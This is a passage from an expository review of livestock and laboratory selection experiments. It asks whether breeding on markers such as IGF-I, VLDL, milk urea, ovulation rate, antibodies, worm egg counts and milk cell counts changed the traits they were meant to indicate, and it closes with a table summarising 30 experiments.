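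American researchers had meanwhile run the experiment that the pig programmes left out, breeding one line of Angus cattle for high IGF-I and another for low. They selected on the average of three blood samples taken after weaning, as *Estimates of inbreeding depression for serum insulin-like growth factor I concentrations* (2010) describes. Lancaster measured feed intake in 95 calves from the two lines. In the first experiment, on a diet of mostly roughage, low-line calves ate 0.26 kilograms a day less than expected and high-line calves 0.24 kilograms more, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. In the second, on a grain diet, the lines did not differ.

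Lancaster's dissertation interpreted this as a sign that IGF-I could help breeders select for efficiency. A later account of the same experiments concluded that selection on the hormone had only a minimal effect. The later conclusion is closer to the data, but the experiments were too small to establish decoupling. With 42 calves from the low line and 53 from the high line, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. To produce a difference that large, the lines would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations apart in IGF-I if the 2005 correlation is right, or about three if the 2009 estimate for young cattle is right.

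Drift adds to the uncertainty, but less than in most laboratory lines because the herd was large. Inbreeding in the calves was only 6.8% by the end of the selection experiment. At that level, drift would typically separate the lines by about a third of a standard deviation in residual feed intake.

### Broilers bred on fat in the blood

Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, provide a better candidate for success. Decades of breeding for fast growth had made them fat. *Plasma lipoprotein metabolism and genetic variation of fatness in broilers* (1988), a doctoral thesis from Edinburgh, puts fat at 15 to 20% of their body weight. Direct selection for leaner birds works, but breeders cannot measure a live bird's fat accurately, so they have to kill its siblings and weigh the fat in the abdomen. With 200 mothers and five offspring from each, that means killing 1,000 birds each generation.

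In the early 1980s, Whitehead and Griffin, at Roslin near Edinburgh, selected chickens on a blood measurement instead. A chicken's liver makes most of its fat and sends it through the blood to the fat tissue in particles called very-low-density lipoproteins (VLDL). A bird with a lot of VLDL in its blood is supplying its fat tissue with a lot of fat. To measure VLDL, the researchers took about a millilitre of blood from a wing vein and added substances that make the particles clump. Samples with more VLDL became cloudier. One person could test 40 samples an hour, and all the birds survived.

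VLDL initially looked like an excellent marker, with a heritability of about 0.5 and a phenotypic correlation with body fat of 0.70 in males and 0.65 in females. After seven generations, birds in the low-VLDL line had about 35% less abdominal fat and 20% less total body fat than a control line, and they converted feed into growth 6.2% more efficiently. Body weight at seven weeks did not differ, so selection on the marker reduced fat without reducing growth, as a breeder would want.

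The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from these figures. The control line had undergone some selection, so it may have changed too, and the experiment had only one high line and one low line.

Evidence from other flocks makes drift an unlikely explanation. *Relationships between plasma lipoproteins and glucose in fasted chickens selected for leanness* (Hermier, Salichon and Whitehead, 1991) compared the Scottish birds with two pairs of French lines. Breeders had selected one pair on the abdominal fat of siblings and the other on blood glucose, which tends to be lower in fat chickens.

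| Basis of selection | Generations | Difference in abdominal fat | VLDL in the fatter line | Glucose in the fatter line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal fat of siblings | 7 | Largest | Higher | Lower |
| VLDL | 5 | Intermediate | Higher | Lower |
| Glucose | 4 | Smallest, but significant | Higher, not significantly | Lower |

Selecting on either VLDL or fatness changed the other. Few of the other markers have been shown to have this two-way link with the trait they indicate. The French lines came from different stock, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to the genetics of one founding flock.

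In the glucose lines, the phenotypic correlation between glucose and fatness was weak, at −0.10 in males and −0.24 in females. The estimated genetic correlations were much stronger, at −0.61 and −1.03, although such estimates can be rough, and a true correlation cannot be below −1. Selection for high glucose made the birds leaner, so the phenotypic correlation understated the marker's usefulness, as it did for IGF-I in pigs.

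Direct selection was still the most effective. After seven generations, the fat line in the French sibling programme had up to four times as much abdominal fat as the lean line, compared with 2.8 times in the Scottish VLDL lines, though the comparison is rough because the programmes used different birds. But selecting on VLDL achieved much of the same result without killing a thousand birds in each round of selection.

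### Limits and side effects in the broilers

Between the fourth and seventh generations, the low-VLDL line barely got leaner. Its VLDL reading fell by about 14%, from 0.070 to 0.060, but its body fat fell only from 137 to 134 grams per kilogram. Over the same period, the phenotypic correlation between VLDL and fatness dropped from 0.70 to 0.15. The high line continued to respond, and direct selection in France had not reached a limit after seven generations.

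Some of the fall in the correlation may reflect how little the birds still differed in VLDL. When nearly every bird has a low reading, small errors in the blood test hide much of the remaining relationship. The marker also has a physical limit. The Edinburgh thesis estimated from radioactive tracers that only about 55% of the fat that broilers store arrives from the blood, while the fat tissue makes the rest. Lowering VLDL does not directly reduce the fat made in the tissue. A bird also needs some VLDL to carry fat to its other tissues, so natural selection may oppose further reductions.

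The fat tissue may also have compensated by taking more fat out of the blood, which it does with an enzyme called lipoprotein lipase. Each gram of abdominal fat had about three times as much of this enzyme activity in the low-VLDL line as in the high-VLDL line. When birds were selected on fatness itself, by contrast, the lean birds had less activity in the whole fat pad. Selecting on fat weight acts against every route by which a bird gets fat, whereas selecting on VLDL acts against one route and leaves the others free to change. This explanation is tentative, because the low-VLDL birds also had more enzyme activity in their muscles, which may have burned the fat instead of storing it.

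The worst side effects appeared in the high-VLDL line. *Plasma oestrogen and triglyceride concentrations and reproductive characteristics of broiler chickens* (Hocking, McCormack and Whitehead, 1992) reports on hens from both lines after ten generations of selection. When the hens could eat freely, 71% of the high line and 26% of the low line died, and few of the high-line survivors laid eggs. These results are mostly reassuring because a breeder would keep the low line, but they do not show whether low-line hens are healthier than ordinary broilers.

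VLDL is a useful marker of fatness in some birds but not others. In Japanese quail its genetic correlation with fatness was about 0.5, and in turkeys the birds with the least VLDL were leaner. In ducks, which are much fatter than chickens and would benefit most from such a test, researchers found little relationship. The thesis suggests that a duck's fat tissue may make more of its own fat, which would explain the result because less of the fat would pass through the blood.

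### Milk urea and nitrogen in urine

Dairy farmers in New Zealand have recently tried to breed cows that pollute less, using urea in milk as a marker. Cows on fresh pasture eat more protein than they need. Microbes in the rumen, the first chamber of the stomach, turn the surplus into ammonia, the liver turns the ammonia into urea, and the kidneys pass most of the urea into the urine. Nitrogen from the urine leaches into rivers and groundwater, and some escapes as nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. A little of the urea also enters the milk, which farms already send for routine testing, and this is far easier than collecting all the urine from a grazing cow.

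When farmers feed less protein, urea falls in both milk and urine. Beatson, Meier and colleagues calculated in *Genetic variation in milk urea nitrogen concentration of dairy cattle* (2019) that breeding from bulls with genes for low milk urea could cut urinary nitrogen by 6.6 kilograms per cow a year in one generation. They assumed that the relationship between milk urea and urinary nitrogen seen when diets change would also hold when genes change. CRV Ambreed, a cattle-breeding company, was already selling semen from "LowN" bulls. According to Rural Delivery's report *CRV Ambreed Low N Dairy Sires*, the benefits depended on the same condition.

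Later trials tested the assumption by comparing cows with high and low breeding values for milk urea. These cows did not come from selected lines, so the trials show whether the genetic link exists but not whether it would persist through generations of selection.

*Grazing dairy cows with low milk urea nitrogen breeding values excrete less* (2020) reports an encouraging first result from a trial at Lincoln University, in which 48 cows wore sensors that recorded how often and how much they urinated. Cows with lower breeding values had less urea in their urine and passed about the same volume. The cows with the lowest breeding values excreted 165 grams less urea nitrogen a day than those with the highest.

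In *Nitrogen Balance of Dairy Cows Divergent for Milk Urea Nitrogen Breeding Values*, the same group (Marshall, Beck and colleagues, 2021) collected all the urine from 16 cows for three days, using technicians who did not know which cows had high breeding values. Milk urea was 15% lower in the cows with low breeding values, but daily urinary nitrogen did not differ significantly between the groups. On ryegrass, the cows with low breeding values produced more dilute urine, but more of it. Feed had a much clearer effect. Cows on ryegrass passed 36% more urinary nitrogen a day than cows on plantain, a pasture herb, partly because they had eaten more nitrogen.

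This trial had eight cows in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. But it measured the target more completely than the grazing trial, which had to combine urine samples with sensor readings.

An experiment in Germany suggests why milk urea could differ between cows without a matching difference in urine. Müller, Görs and colleagues (2021), in *Differences between Holstein dairy cows in renal clearance rate of urea*, compared ten pairs of cows. Each pair came from the same farm and ate the same diet, but one cow was high in milk urea and the other low. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the high cows did not excrete more urea in their urine. Their kidneys removed urea from the blood more slowly, so it built up there and passed into the milk. Once the level in the blood is high enough, a slow kidney removes as much urea each day as a fast one. A lower-protein diet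 did reduce urinary nitrogen in these cows. Milk urea can therefore be a good guide to a herd's diet even when it is a poor guide to which cows pollute less. The researchers chose the cows on their milk records, so the experiment did not separate inherited differences from others.

Marshall and colleagues argue that low-urea cows could still help. On ryegrass, each urination contained 28% less urea nitrogen, and they estimated that 23% less nitrate would leach from each urine patch. But these cows tended to urinate more often. In the equation they used, leaching rises almost in proportion to the nitrogen in the patch. If the same daily total of nitrogen is spread over more patches, the equation implies that the urine's contribution to leaching would fall by only about 3%. In 2025, The Dairy Site's *Research shows how to slash nitrate leaching from dairy cows* was still promoting low-urea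 cows, citing the 28% figure for each patch and the 165 grams from the earlier trial.

In *Nitrogen Use Efficiency and Excretion in Grazing Cows with High and Low*, Correa-Luna, Donaghy and colleagues (2021) compared 306 cows on two farms. Milk urea was 28% lower in the low group on both farms, but urinary nitrogen was almost the same, at 149 against 150 grams a day on one farm and 237 against 241 on the other. The urinary figures seem to be estimated from feed and milk instead of measured in urine, so they are weaker evidence than the number of cows suggests. The low group also gave 7% less milk on one farm and 11% less on the other.

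Even if the marker works in individual cows, a farm may not benefit much. Ariyarathne, Correa-Luna and colleagues (2021), in *Can Nitrogen Excretion of Dairy Cows Be Reduced by Genetic Selection*, modelled ten years of breeding in New Zealand. With the existing selection index, which ignores milk urea, urinary nitrogen fell by 10.5 kilograms per hectare. Adding selection against milk urea increased the reduction to 14.1 kilograms, but milk yield fell by 136 kilograms per hectare instead of 30. The number of cows per hectare mattered more than the nitrogen each cow excreted. The model's method also favoured the marker, because it calculated a milking cow's urinary nitrogen partly from her milk urea. If slow kidneys explain the differences between cows, as they did in Germany, the extra reduction of 3.6 kilograms could shrink or disappear.

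## Selecting one part of a larger outcome

Selecting for one part of a trait can do little to improve the whole trait, even though a part ought to be a safer marker than a by-product. Milk urea is only a by-product of the process that farmers want to change, so a slow kidney can raise the urea in a cow's milk without changing how much nitrogen she excretes. Breeders who wanted larger litters tried selecting for *ovulation rate*, the number of eggs a female releases in one cycle, because a sow cannot bear more piglets than she releases eggs. Ovulation rate rose readily in pigs, mice and rabbits, but litter size rose much less or not at all.

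### Eggs and survival

Litter size is the number of eggs multiplied by the share that survive to birth. Suppose a sow releases 15 eggs and 60% of them become piglets, giving a litter of 9. If selection adds four eggs and survival stays at 60%, the litter grows to 11.4. If survival falls to 50%, the litter grows only to 9.5, and at 47% it doesn't grow at all.

On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

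log(litter size) = log(eggs) + log(survival)

If genes that add 1% to the number of eggs also change survival by b%, litter size changes by about (1 + b)%. The whole gain in eggs carries over to the litter when b is zero, none of it does when b is −1, and the litter shrinks when b is below −1. In the example, b is about −0.77, so litter size rises by only about 0.23%. A marker can therefore be part of the target trait and still have no useful genetic correlation with it.

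Survival may fall because the uterus runs out of room. *Uterine capacity* is usually defined as the number of piglets the uterus can support until birth when embryos are plentiful. If a sow's uterus can support nine, extra eggs increase her litter size only while she has fewer than nine viable embryos. *Placental accommodations for transport and metabolism during intra-uterine crowding in pigs* adds that severe crowding can even reduce the number of survivors, because competition leaves fewer embryos with enough space.

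Ovulation rate appealed to breeders mainly because it is more heritable than litter size. Rosendo, Druet and colleagues (2007), in *Direct responses to six generations of selection for ovulation rate or prenatal*, estimated heritabilities of 0.34 and 0.17 in French Large White pigs. Breeders can also measure ovulation rate at puberty, before a sow has had a litter. They anaesthetise her and count the corpora lutea, the small bodies that form on the ovary where eggs have been released.

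### Pigs bred for more eggs

Researchers in Nebraska began selecting pigs for ovulation rate in 1967. After nine generations, the selected line released about 3.7 more eggs than an unselected line. In *Direct responses to selection for increased litter size, decreased age at puberty*, Lamberson, Johnson and colleagues (1991) estimated that litter size had risen by 0.089 pigs per generation (standard error 0.058), or 0.8 pigs in all. They calculated that only 20% of the extra eggs had become piglets.

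That percentage makes the result look worse than it was, because many eggs fail in ordinary sows too. At the normal survival rate of about 63%, 3.7 extra eggs would have produced 2.3 extra piglets. Lower survival therefore cancelled about two thirds of the possible gain.

The Nebraska group then stopped selecting and bred both lines at random. Over the next 11 generations, the high-ovulation line averaged 2.9 more eggs and 0.74 more piglets than the control line, and its litters were larger in every generation. But the experiment had only one line of each kind, and both were about 6% inbred at the start of this period and nearly 15% towards its end. If litter size has a heritability of 0.15, genetic drift would typically separate two lines this inbred by about half a piglet at first and 0.8 later, so it could account for much of the difference.

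In France, Rosendo and colleagues selected for ovulation rate for six generations. Ovulation rate rose by 0.49 eggs per generation, while litter size rose by 0.08 piglets (standard error 0.11), and they reported no response in litter size. The Nebraska group had concluded from an almost identical estimate, 0.09, that selecting for ovulation rate does increase litter size. The two groups differ mostly in how they describe a small gain with a wide margin of error.

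The French result is not clear evidence of decoupling either. Rosendo and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of 0.41 between ovulation rate and litter size. Given how much ovulation rate changed, the formula for a correlated response predicts a gain of about 0.16 piglets per generation, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

Experiments on other species also found small gains in litter size or none. Lamberson and colleagues cite one in which 15 generations of selection gave mice four or five extra eggs, but first litters grew by only 0.07 pups per generation over the first 11. Another group selected mice for 12 generations without increasing litter size. In rabbits, ten generations of selection added about two eggs, but *Ovarian Transcriptomic Analysis Reveals Differential Expression Genes Associated with Cell Death Process* reports that litter size did not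 improve, mainly because prenatal survival fell by 12%.

By the French estimates, selecting on ovulation rate should increase litter size about 58% as much per generation as selecting on litter size itself, at equal selection intensity. The Nebraska response was about 75% of what researchers had predicted for direct selection. Ovulation rate is probably a real but inferior marker of litter size in pigs, and measuring it requires an anaesthetic, whereas measuring litter size only requires counting piglets.

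### When the extra embryos die

An experiment on another set of pig lines shows when the advantage in eggs disappears. In *Number of fetuses and conceptus growth throughout gestation in lines of pigs*, Freking, Leymaster and colleagues (2007) studied a line selected for ovulation rate for 11 generations, a line selected for uterine capacity, and an unselected line. They removed one ovary and one uterine horn from each young female. The remaining ovary compensates by releasing more eggs, so one horn has to hold nearly as many embryos as two normally would. They then counted live fetuses at several stages of pregnancy, which lasts about 114 days.

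| Line | Eggs | Live at day 25 | Live at day 45 | Live at day 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for ovulation rate | 18.0 | 13.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Unselected | 15.0 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Selected for uterine capacity | 14.0 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

At day 25, the high-ovulation line still had three more embryos than the unselected line, but by day 45 this lead was gone. About 72% of the eggs in each line had become live embryos by day 25, so the extra eggs were good enough to start developing. Most of the extra loss came later, when the embryos needed more space. This fits a shortage of room better than a shortage of good eggs, although Rosendo and colleagues list immature eggs among the possible causes in their own pigs.

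The surgery makes crowding worse than it would be in a normal sow, so the table probably exaggerates the problem. The high-ovulation line's small deficit at day 105 is also within the margin of error. The experiment is better evidence of when the losses occur than of how many piglets an ordinary sow of this line would bear.

### Selecting for survival as well

If uterine space limits litter size, selecting for uterine capacity should increase it more than selecting for the number of eggs released. *Effects of parity and selection for uterine capacity on sow litter performance* (Freking and Vallet, 2014) compared the uterine-capacity line with the unselected line in sows that had not had surgery. The selected sows had 1.3 more live piglets and 0.5 fewer stillborn piglets per litter, and weaned 1.6 more. Piglets weighed the same at birth in both lines. Earlier work had found that young females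 of the selected line released about one fewer egg than unselected ones, so the larger litters came from better survival. Genetic drift may also have contributed to the difference between the lines.

Rosendo and colleagues bred a second French line for prenatal survival, adjusting each sow's score for the number of eggs she had released. Litter size rose by 0.24 piglets per generation (standard error 0.11), which matches the formula's prediction, but survival itself did not rise significantly. Part of the gain came from a small increase in eggs, and the researchers could have missed a small rise in survival because its measurement is noisy. They predicted that selecting directly for litter size would have added 0.40 piglets per generation.

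The best comparison of methods is a study in mice, because it used three replicates of every line. Kochera Kirby and Nielsen (1993), in *Alternative Methods of Selection for Litter Size in Mice*, reported 21 generations of selection on litter size, on uterine capacity, or on an index combining the number of eggs with the share that survived. To measure uterine capacity, they removed one ovary so that all the embryos had to grow on one side of the uterus. After selection ended, intact females from the litter-size lines had 4.09 more pups per litter than unselected mice, those from the index lines had 3.17 more, and those from the uterine-capacity lines had 1.67 more.

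For the first 13 generations, the index did as well as direct selection, adding 0.17 pups per generation against 0.15 for direct selection. Over the next eight, it added only 0.13 against 0.25. Kochera Kirby and Nielsen thought the weights in the index had gone out of date. They had calculated them from the founding population, which released 13.2 eggs on average, and by the end the index lines were releasing 16.4.

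Direct selection avoids this problem because it favours improvement in whichever part limits a female's litter, and the breeder does not need to know which part that is. Clutter, Kochera Kirby and Nielsen (1994), in *Uterine Capacity and Ovulation Rate in Mice Selected 21 Generations on Alternative*, removed one ovary from 1,932 females of these lines and counted their fetuses late in pregnancy. Females from the litter-size lines carried 11.6 fetuses, those from the uterine-capacity lines 10.6, and unselected females 9.3. Selection on litter size had therefore improved uterine capacity at least as much as selection on capacity itself, and had also raised ovulation rate by about three eggs.

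These results support direct selection wherever a breeder can apply it strictly. Large programmes that selected exceptionally prolific sows raised the French Large White breed's litter size by almost three piglets in 15 years. Rosendo and colleagues calculated that selecting on an index of egg count and survival would beat direct selection in this breed by only a few percent. They advised against it because counting eggs adds cost.

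### Larger litters and weaker piglets

Litter size is itself only part of what pig farmers want, which is many healthy piglets at weaning. Commercial breeders have increased litter size so much through selection that the same kind of compensation now appears one stage later. According to *Relationship Between the Estimated Breeding Values for Litter Traits at Birth and*, modern sows in some herds release an average of 25 to 30 eggs, more than their uterine capacity can support. Their piglets have become lighter at birth and more uneven in size.

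Surgery on present-day pigs supports crowding as the cause. In *Surgical alteration of uterine space influences embryonic loss and fetal growth in*, researchers changed how much uterine space each fetus had. With more space, the litters were more even and the fetuses had fewer signs of stunted growth. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between litter size and birth weight because the researchers changed the space themselves.

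The French experimental lines had a similar problem after birth. Rosendo, Druet and Gogue (2007), in *Correlated responses for litter traits to six generations of selection for ovulation*, found that the number of live-born piglets rose only in the line selected for prenatal survival, by 0.22 per generation. But they concluded that selecting on the components of litter size led to undesirable trends in survival from birth to weaning. A breeder who counted piglets only at birth would overestimate the benefit. In the uterine-capacity line, by contrast, the advantage lasted until weaning.

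### Antibodies and disease

Disease resistance also has several parts. Antibodies are proteins that attach to microbes in the blood and other body fluids. Other defences work inside tissues and cells, where antibodies have little effect. Macrophages, for instance, are white blood cells that swallow and digest microbes. Infecting every candidate parent with a range of diseases would be cruel and expensive, so some breeders have selected on antibody levels instead. They usually inject the animal with sheep red blood cells, which are harmless but foreign, and measure how much antibody it makes.

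Guido Biozzi and colleagues in France started the best-known experiment of this kind more than 60 years ago. They measured antibodies to sheep red cells in outbred Swiss mice and bred from the highest and lowest responders. *Epigenetic–Genetic Coupling and Understanding the Molecular and Cellular Basis of Lamarckian Inheritance* describes the design and reports that stable lines took more than 20 generations to obtain.

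The high-antibody mice generally did better against microbes that antibodies can reach, while the low-antibody mice did better against some that live inside cells, such as *Salmonella typhimurium*. Biozzi's group traced much of the difference between the lines to macrophages, which broke down foreign material faster in the low line. This left less material to provoke antibodies but destroyed more of the microbes that live inside macrophages. Breeding for high antibody levels had therefore partly selected for slower digestion by macrophages.

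Later mouse lines showed in another way that resistance to infection does not depend on antibodies alone. *Trypanosoma cruzi Infection in Genetically Selected Mouse Lines* describes mice bred for strong or weak inflammation, the swelling and gathering of white cells at the site of an injury. Both lines make similar amounts of antibody, yet they differ in their resistance to various bacterial infections. A breeder who measured only antibodies would have judged the two lines equally resistant. In the same research, however, when Biozzi's type of mice were infected with *Trypanosoma cruzi*, the parasite that causes Chagas disease, the high-antibody line resisted better.

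Chickens also responded strongly to selection on antibodies. *Genome-wide association study of disease resilience traits from a natural polymicrobial disease* describes nine generations of selection on antibodies measured five days after an injection of sheep red cells. The high-antibody and low-antibody lines came to carry different variants of the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), a group of genes whose proteins display fragments of microbes to white blood cells. These variants also explained a significant part of the differences in antibody production within each line. An MHC variant that displays fragments of sheep cells well may not display fragments of a particular virus well, which is a plausible reason for mixed results against real diseases.

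The results were mixed in separate lines at Virginia Polytechnic Institute. William Gross, Paul Siegel and colleagues reported in 1980 that the high-antibody chickens resisted *Mycoplasma gallisepticum*, a cause of respiratory disease, and the gut parasite *Eimeria necatrix* better than the low-antibody chickens did, but resisted the bacterium *E. coli* less well. In *Serum biochemical profiles are distinct between White Leghorn chicken lines selected for* (2026), Assumpcao, Caputi and colleagues reported that lines of this kind also differ in blood chemistry, so antibodies are not the only possible reason for differences in health.

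Bonnie Mallard and colleagues in Canada selected Yorkshire pigs on a broader marker for eight generations. It combined several immune responses, including antibodies and *cell-mediated immunity*, in which white blood cells attack infected cells directly. *Selection of pigs for improved coping with health and environmental challenges* reports heritabilities from 0 for one measure of white-cell function to 0.25 for an antibody response. Selecting on both kinds of response should reduce the risk of improving one at the other's expense, which happened in Biozzi's mice.

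Researchers infected the pigs with *Mycoplasma hyorhinis*, a bacterium that inflames the linings of the chest and abdomen. High-line pigs had significantly less of this inflammation and grew faster than pigs of the low and control lines. However, Ulf Magnusson and colleagues reported in 1998 that the high line had more severe arthritis from the same infection. A stronger immune response can damage the animal's own tissue, so it is not always better, even against a single microbe.

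The comparison with the control line suggests that selection improved the high line rather than only weakening the low one. The comparison covers only one infection and one set of lines. These pigs are reasonable evidence that selecting for a combined immune marker can reduce some kinds of disease, but they do not establish general resistance.

### Worm eggs in sheep dung

Sheep farmers want animals that stay healthy on pasture full of parasitic worms. Counting the worms inside a sheep requires killing it, so breeders count worm eggs in its dung. This *faecal egg count* comes from a real infection, unlike an antibody reading.

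*The cost of host genetic resistance on body condition* describes how French researchers give each lamb 10,000 larvae of *Haemonchus contortus*, a blood-sucking stomach worm, and then count the worm's eggs. Because every lamb is infected, a low count cannot simply mean that a lamb has not been exposed to worms. The researchers then clear the infection with a drug and repeat the procedure. The second count measures how well the lamb's immune system responds to a worm it has encountered before. They combine the two counts to choose parents for a resistant and a susceptible line.

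In New Zealand, AgResearch relied on natural infections. It selected Romney sheep from 1978 and Perendale sheep from 1986 on egg counts alone, according to *Signatures of selection in sheep bred for resistance or susceptibility to gastrointestinal*. The Perendale lines came to differ almost fivefold in egg count, so the marker itself responds very well to selection.

A low egg count can mean that a sheep has few worms, or that its worms lay few eggs. Either helps the whole flock, because the eggs hatch on the pasture and infect other sheep. Each generation of resistant sheep therefore grazes cleaner grass. *An explicit immunogenetic model of gastrointestinal nematode infection in sheep* simulated ten generations of selection with this effect included. In the simulation, egg counts fell 1.7 times as fast as the ordinary formula for direct selection predicts. With litter size, by contrast,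 a change in one part set off an opposing change in another.

The worms could in theory evolve to overcome the sheep's resistance, which would be another form of compensation. *Adaptation of gastrointestinal nematode parasites to host genotype* reports that experiments have not yet detected this. One proposed reason is that a few susceptible sheep carry most of the worms, so most worms gain little from adapting to resistant hosts.

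For the individual sheep, the number of worms matters more than the number of eggs. Stewart Bisset and colleagues found in 1996 that Romney lambs bred for low egg counts carried fewer worms than lambs bred for high counts. The fall in egg counts therefore comes at least partly from sheep carrying fewer worms, not only from worms laying fewer eggs.

It is less clear whether the sheep also grow better. *Gene expression profiling of Naïve sheep genetically resistant and susceptible to gastrointestinal* found no significant difference in weight between resistant and susceptible Perendale lambs that had never been exposed to worms. With only four lambs per line, averaging 23 kilograms, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about nine kilograms or more. It also could not show whether resistant lambs grow better when worms are present, which is what a farmer would want to know.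 In the French lines, resistance came with some loss of body condition, a measure of fat and muscle reserves.

Diarrhoea is a particular problem because it soils the wool around the tail and attracts flies that lay their eggs there. *Evaluation of Animal-Based Indicators to Be Used in a Welfare Assessment Protocol* links soiled wool to heavier worm infections but also to rich spring grass, so it is not specific to worms. In Western Australia, John Karlsson and Johan Greeff found that breeding Merino sheep for low worm egg counts did not solve the problem. Some resistant sheep react so strongly to the larvae they swallow that the reaction causes diarrhoea.

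Worms therefore harm sheep both directly and through the sheep's own defence against them. Selecting for low egg counts reduces the direct damage but can increase the damage from the defence. A breeder who wants clean, fast-growing sheep also has to record soiling and growth and include them in a selection index.

### Cells in milk

Breeders have had clearer success against *mastitis*, which is infection and inflammation of the udder. Milk always contains some cells, and many more white blood cells enter it when bacteria infect the udder. The number of cells per millilitre is the *somatic cell count*, and geneticists usually work with its logarithm, the somatic cell score. Dairy farms can measure the count from an ordinary milk sample, and breeding programmes for cattle, sheep and goats already use it.

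The cells counted in milk are part of the udder's defence, so selecting for fewer of them might produce animals that cannot fight infection. A low count could mean that bacteria rarely infect the udder or that the udder responds too weakly when they do. Selection experiments can help to separate these explanations, because researchers can expose lines bred for high and low counts to the same bacteria.

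In 2003, French researchers began breeding Lacaune dairy sheep for high and low cell scores. They mated ewes and rams with extreme breeding values, choosing the rams from the whole Lacaune population, according to *A large database linking the rumen bacterial composition and milk traits in*. Using rams from outside the flock should limit inbreeding and drift, compared with a small closed line. *A validation study of loci associated with mastitis resistance in two French* reports that the lines came to differ by about three genetic standard deviations in cell count.

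The low-score ewes had less mastitis under ordinary farm conditions, whether it caused visible symptoms or was detectable only by a test. In a separate selection experiment on goats, the low-score line was also more resistant. *Host factors determine the evolution of infection with Staphylococcus aureus to gangrenous* reports that the benefit was especially clear for staphylococci, the bacteria that cause most udder infections in sheep and goats. Genetic drift is an unlikely explanation because the results agree across the two species.

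Researchers also deliberately infected some ewes from both lines, which is a more independent test than counting cells again. They used *Staphylococcus epidermidis* first and later *Staphylococcus aureus*, which causes more severe disease. *Gene Expression Profiling of Dendritic Cells Reveals Important Mechanisms Associated with Predisposition* reports that the lines differed in the bacteria recovered, the severity of disease and the formation of abscesses.

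The infected ewes also provide some evidence that a low count does not mean a weak defence. *Transcriptomic analysis of milk somatic cells in mastitis resistant and susceptible sheep* compared gene activity in six ewes from each line. The differences suggested that the resistant ewes were better at recognising bacteria and at moving neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, from the blood into infected tissue. If so, they have fewer cells in their milk on average because they avoid infections or clear them sooner. However, the sample was small, and gene activity is only an indirect sign of how well a defence works.

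Selecting on cell count probably succeeds where selecting on antibodies gave mixed results because the count rises whichever defence fails. An animal can keep a low count by blocking bacteria at the teat, recognising them early or killing them quickly, and selecting for a low count favours all of these. Selecting on antibodies favours only one defence, so the others can weaken. The Lacaune researchers also measured cells every month during milking, so a low average reflected many chances to become infected rather than a single injection of a harmless substance.

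The evidence is less complete for the most dangerous infections. Earlier experiments that infected goats from the high and low lines with *S. aureus* found no obvious differences in their immune responses. A marker that mainly reflects common, mild infections may be less informative about rare, severe ones such as gangrenous mastitis, which can destroy the udder. Breeders who select for low cell counts therefore have good reason to keep recording cases of mastitis, especially severe ones.

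## How often the marker changed without the trait, and why

Selecting on milk cell counts worked in sheep and goats, but most other markers have worked less consistently. The table lists 30 experiments in which researchers bred animals for a marker and also measured a trait it might indicate. "Partly" means the trait changed in some tests or conditions but not in others, or one aspect improved while another got worse. "Unclear" means the experiment was too small or too indirect to detect the expected effect.

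| Animals and marker | Target trait | Did the marker move? | Result for the target | Lines and controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quail, corticosterone | Low fear | Yes, mostly in the high line | Partly | One pair, one control |
| Zebra finches, corticosterone | Boldness | Yes, in the high lines | Opposite | Two pairs, two controls |
| Chickens, corticosterone | Resistance to Marek's disease | Yes | As expected | One pair |
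| Trout, cortisol | Growth | Yes | Partly (only in mixed tanks) | One pair, some unselected fish |
| Mice, corticosterone | Depression-like behaviour | Yes | Partly | One pair |
| Rats, cholinesterase | Maze learning | Yes | No change as predicted | Two pairs |
| Flinders rats, reaction to DFP | Depression-like behaviour | Yes, in the sensitive line | Partly | One pair |
| Honeybees, antennal proteins | Hygienic behaviour | Panel revised each generation | As expected | One stock, one control |
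| Guppies, brain size | Learning | Yes, by 9% | Partly | Three pairs |
| Guppies, telencephalon size | Flexibility, self-control, memory | Yes, by 9.6% | As expected | Three pairs |
| Mice, brain weight (American tests) | Learning | Yes | No change | Three selections, each with a control |
| Mice, brain weight (Moscow) | Learning | Yes | As expected | Three selections in succession |
| Wasps, brain size | Memory | Yes, by 16% | No change | Three pairs, three controls |
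| Angus cattle, IGF-I | Feed efficiency | Yes | Unclear | One pair |
| Broilers, VLDL | Leanness | Yes | As expected | One pair, partly selected control |
| Broilers, blood glucose | Leanness | Yes | As expected | One pair |
| Pigs, ovulation rate (Nebraska, from 1967) | Litter size | Yes, by 3.7 eggs | As expected, but small | One line, one control |
| Pigs, ovulation rate (France) | Litter size | Yes, by about 3 eggs | Unclear | One line, one control |
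| Pigs, ovulation rate (one-horn surgery) | Litter size | Yes, by 3 eggs | Unclear | One line, one control |
| Rabbits, ovulation rate | Litter size | Yes, by about 2 eggs | No change | One line |
| Pigs, prenatal survival | Litter size | Not clearly | As expected | One line, one control |
| Pigs, uterine capacity | Litter size | Yes | As expected | One line, one control |
| Mice, uterine capacity | Litter size | Yes | As expected | Three lines, three controls |
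| Mice, index of eggs and survival | Litter size | Yes | As expected | Three lines, three controls |
| Mice, antibodies | Disease resistance | Yes | Partly | One pair |
| Chickens, antibodies | Disease resistance | Yes | Partly | One pair |
| Pigs, several immune responses | Disease resistance | Yes | Partly | One pair, one control |
| Sheep, worm eggs in dung | Health on wormy pasture | Yes, up to fivefold | Partly | Separate programmes in three countries |
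| Sheep, milk cell count | Resistance to mastitis | Yes | As expected | One pair |
| Goats, milk cell count | Resistance to mastitis | Yes | As expected | One pair |

Milk urea is not in the table because the trials compared existing cows instead of breeding lines of them.

### The four results

The target trait changed as expected in 13 of the 30 experiments and partly as expected in nine. It did not change in four, changed in the wrong direction in one, and gave unclear results in three, so about one experiment in six clearly failed. The markers responded much more reliably, changing in every experiment except the one on prenatal survival and perhaps the one on bees, where the researchers kept changing the panel.

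Another reader could reasonably classify some of these results differently. The Nebraska pigs count as a success, but drift could explain much of their gain of 0.8 piglets. The rabbits are the least certain of the four cases of no change. Counting the unclear results as failures would raise the number of failures from five to eight.

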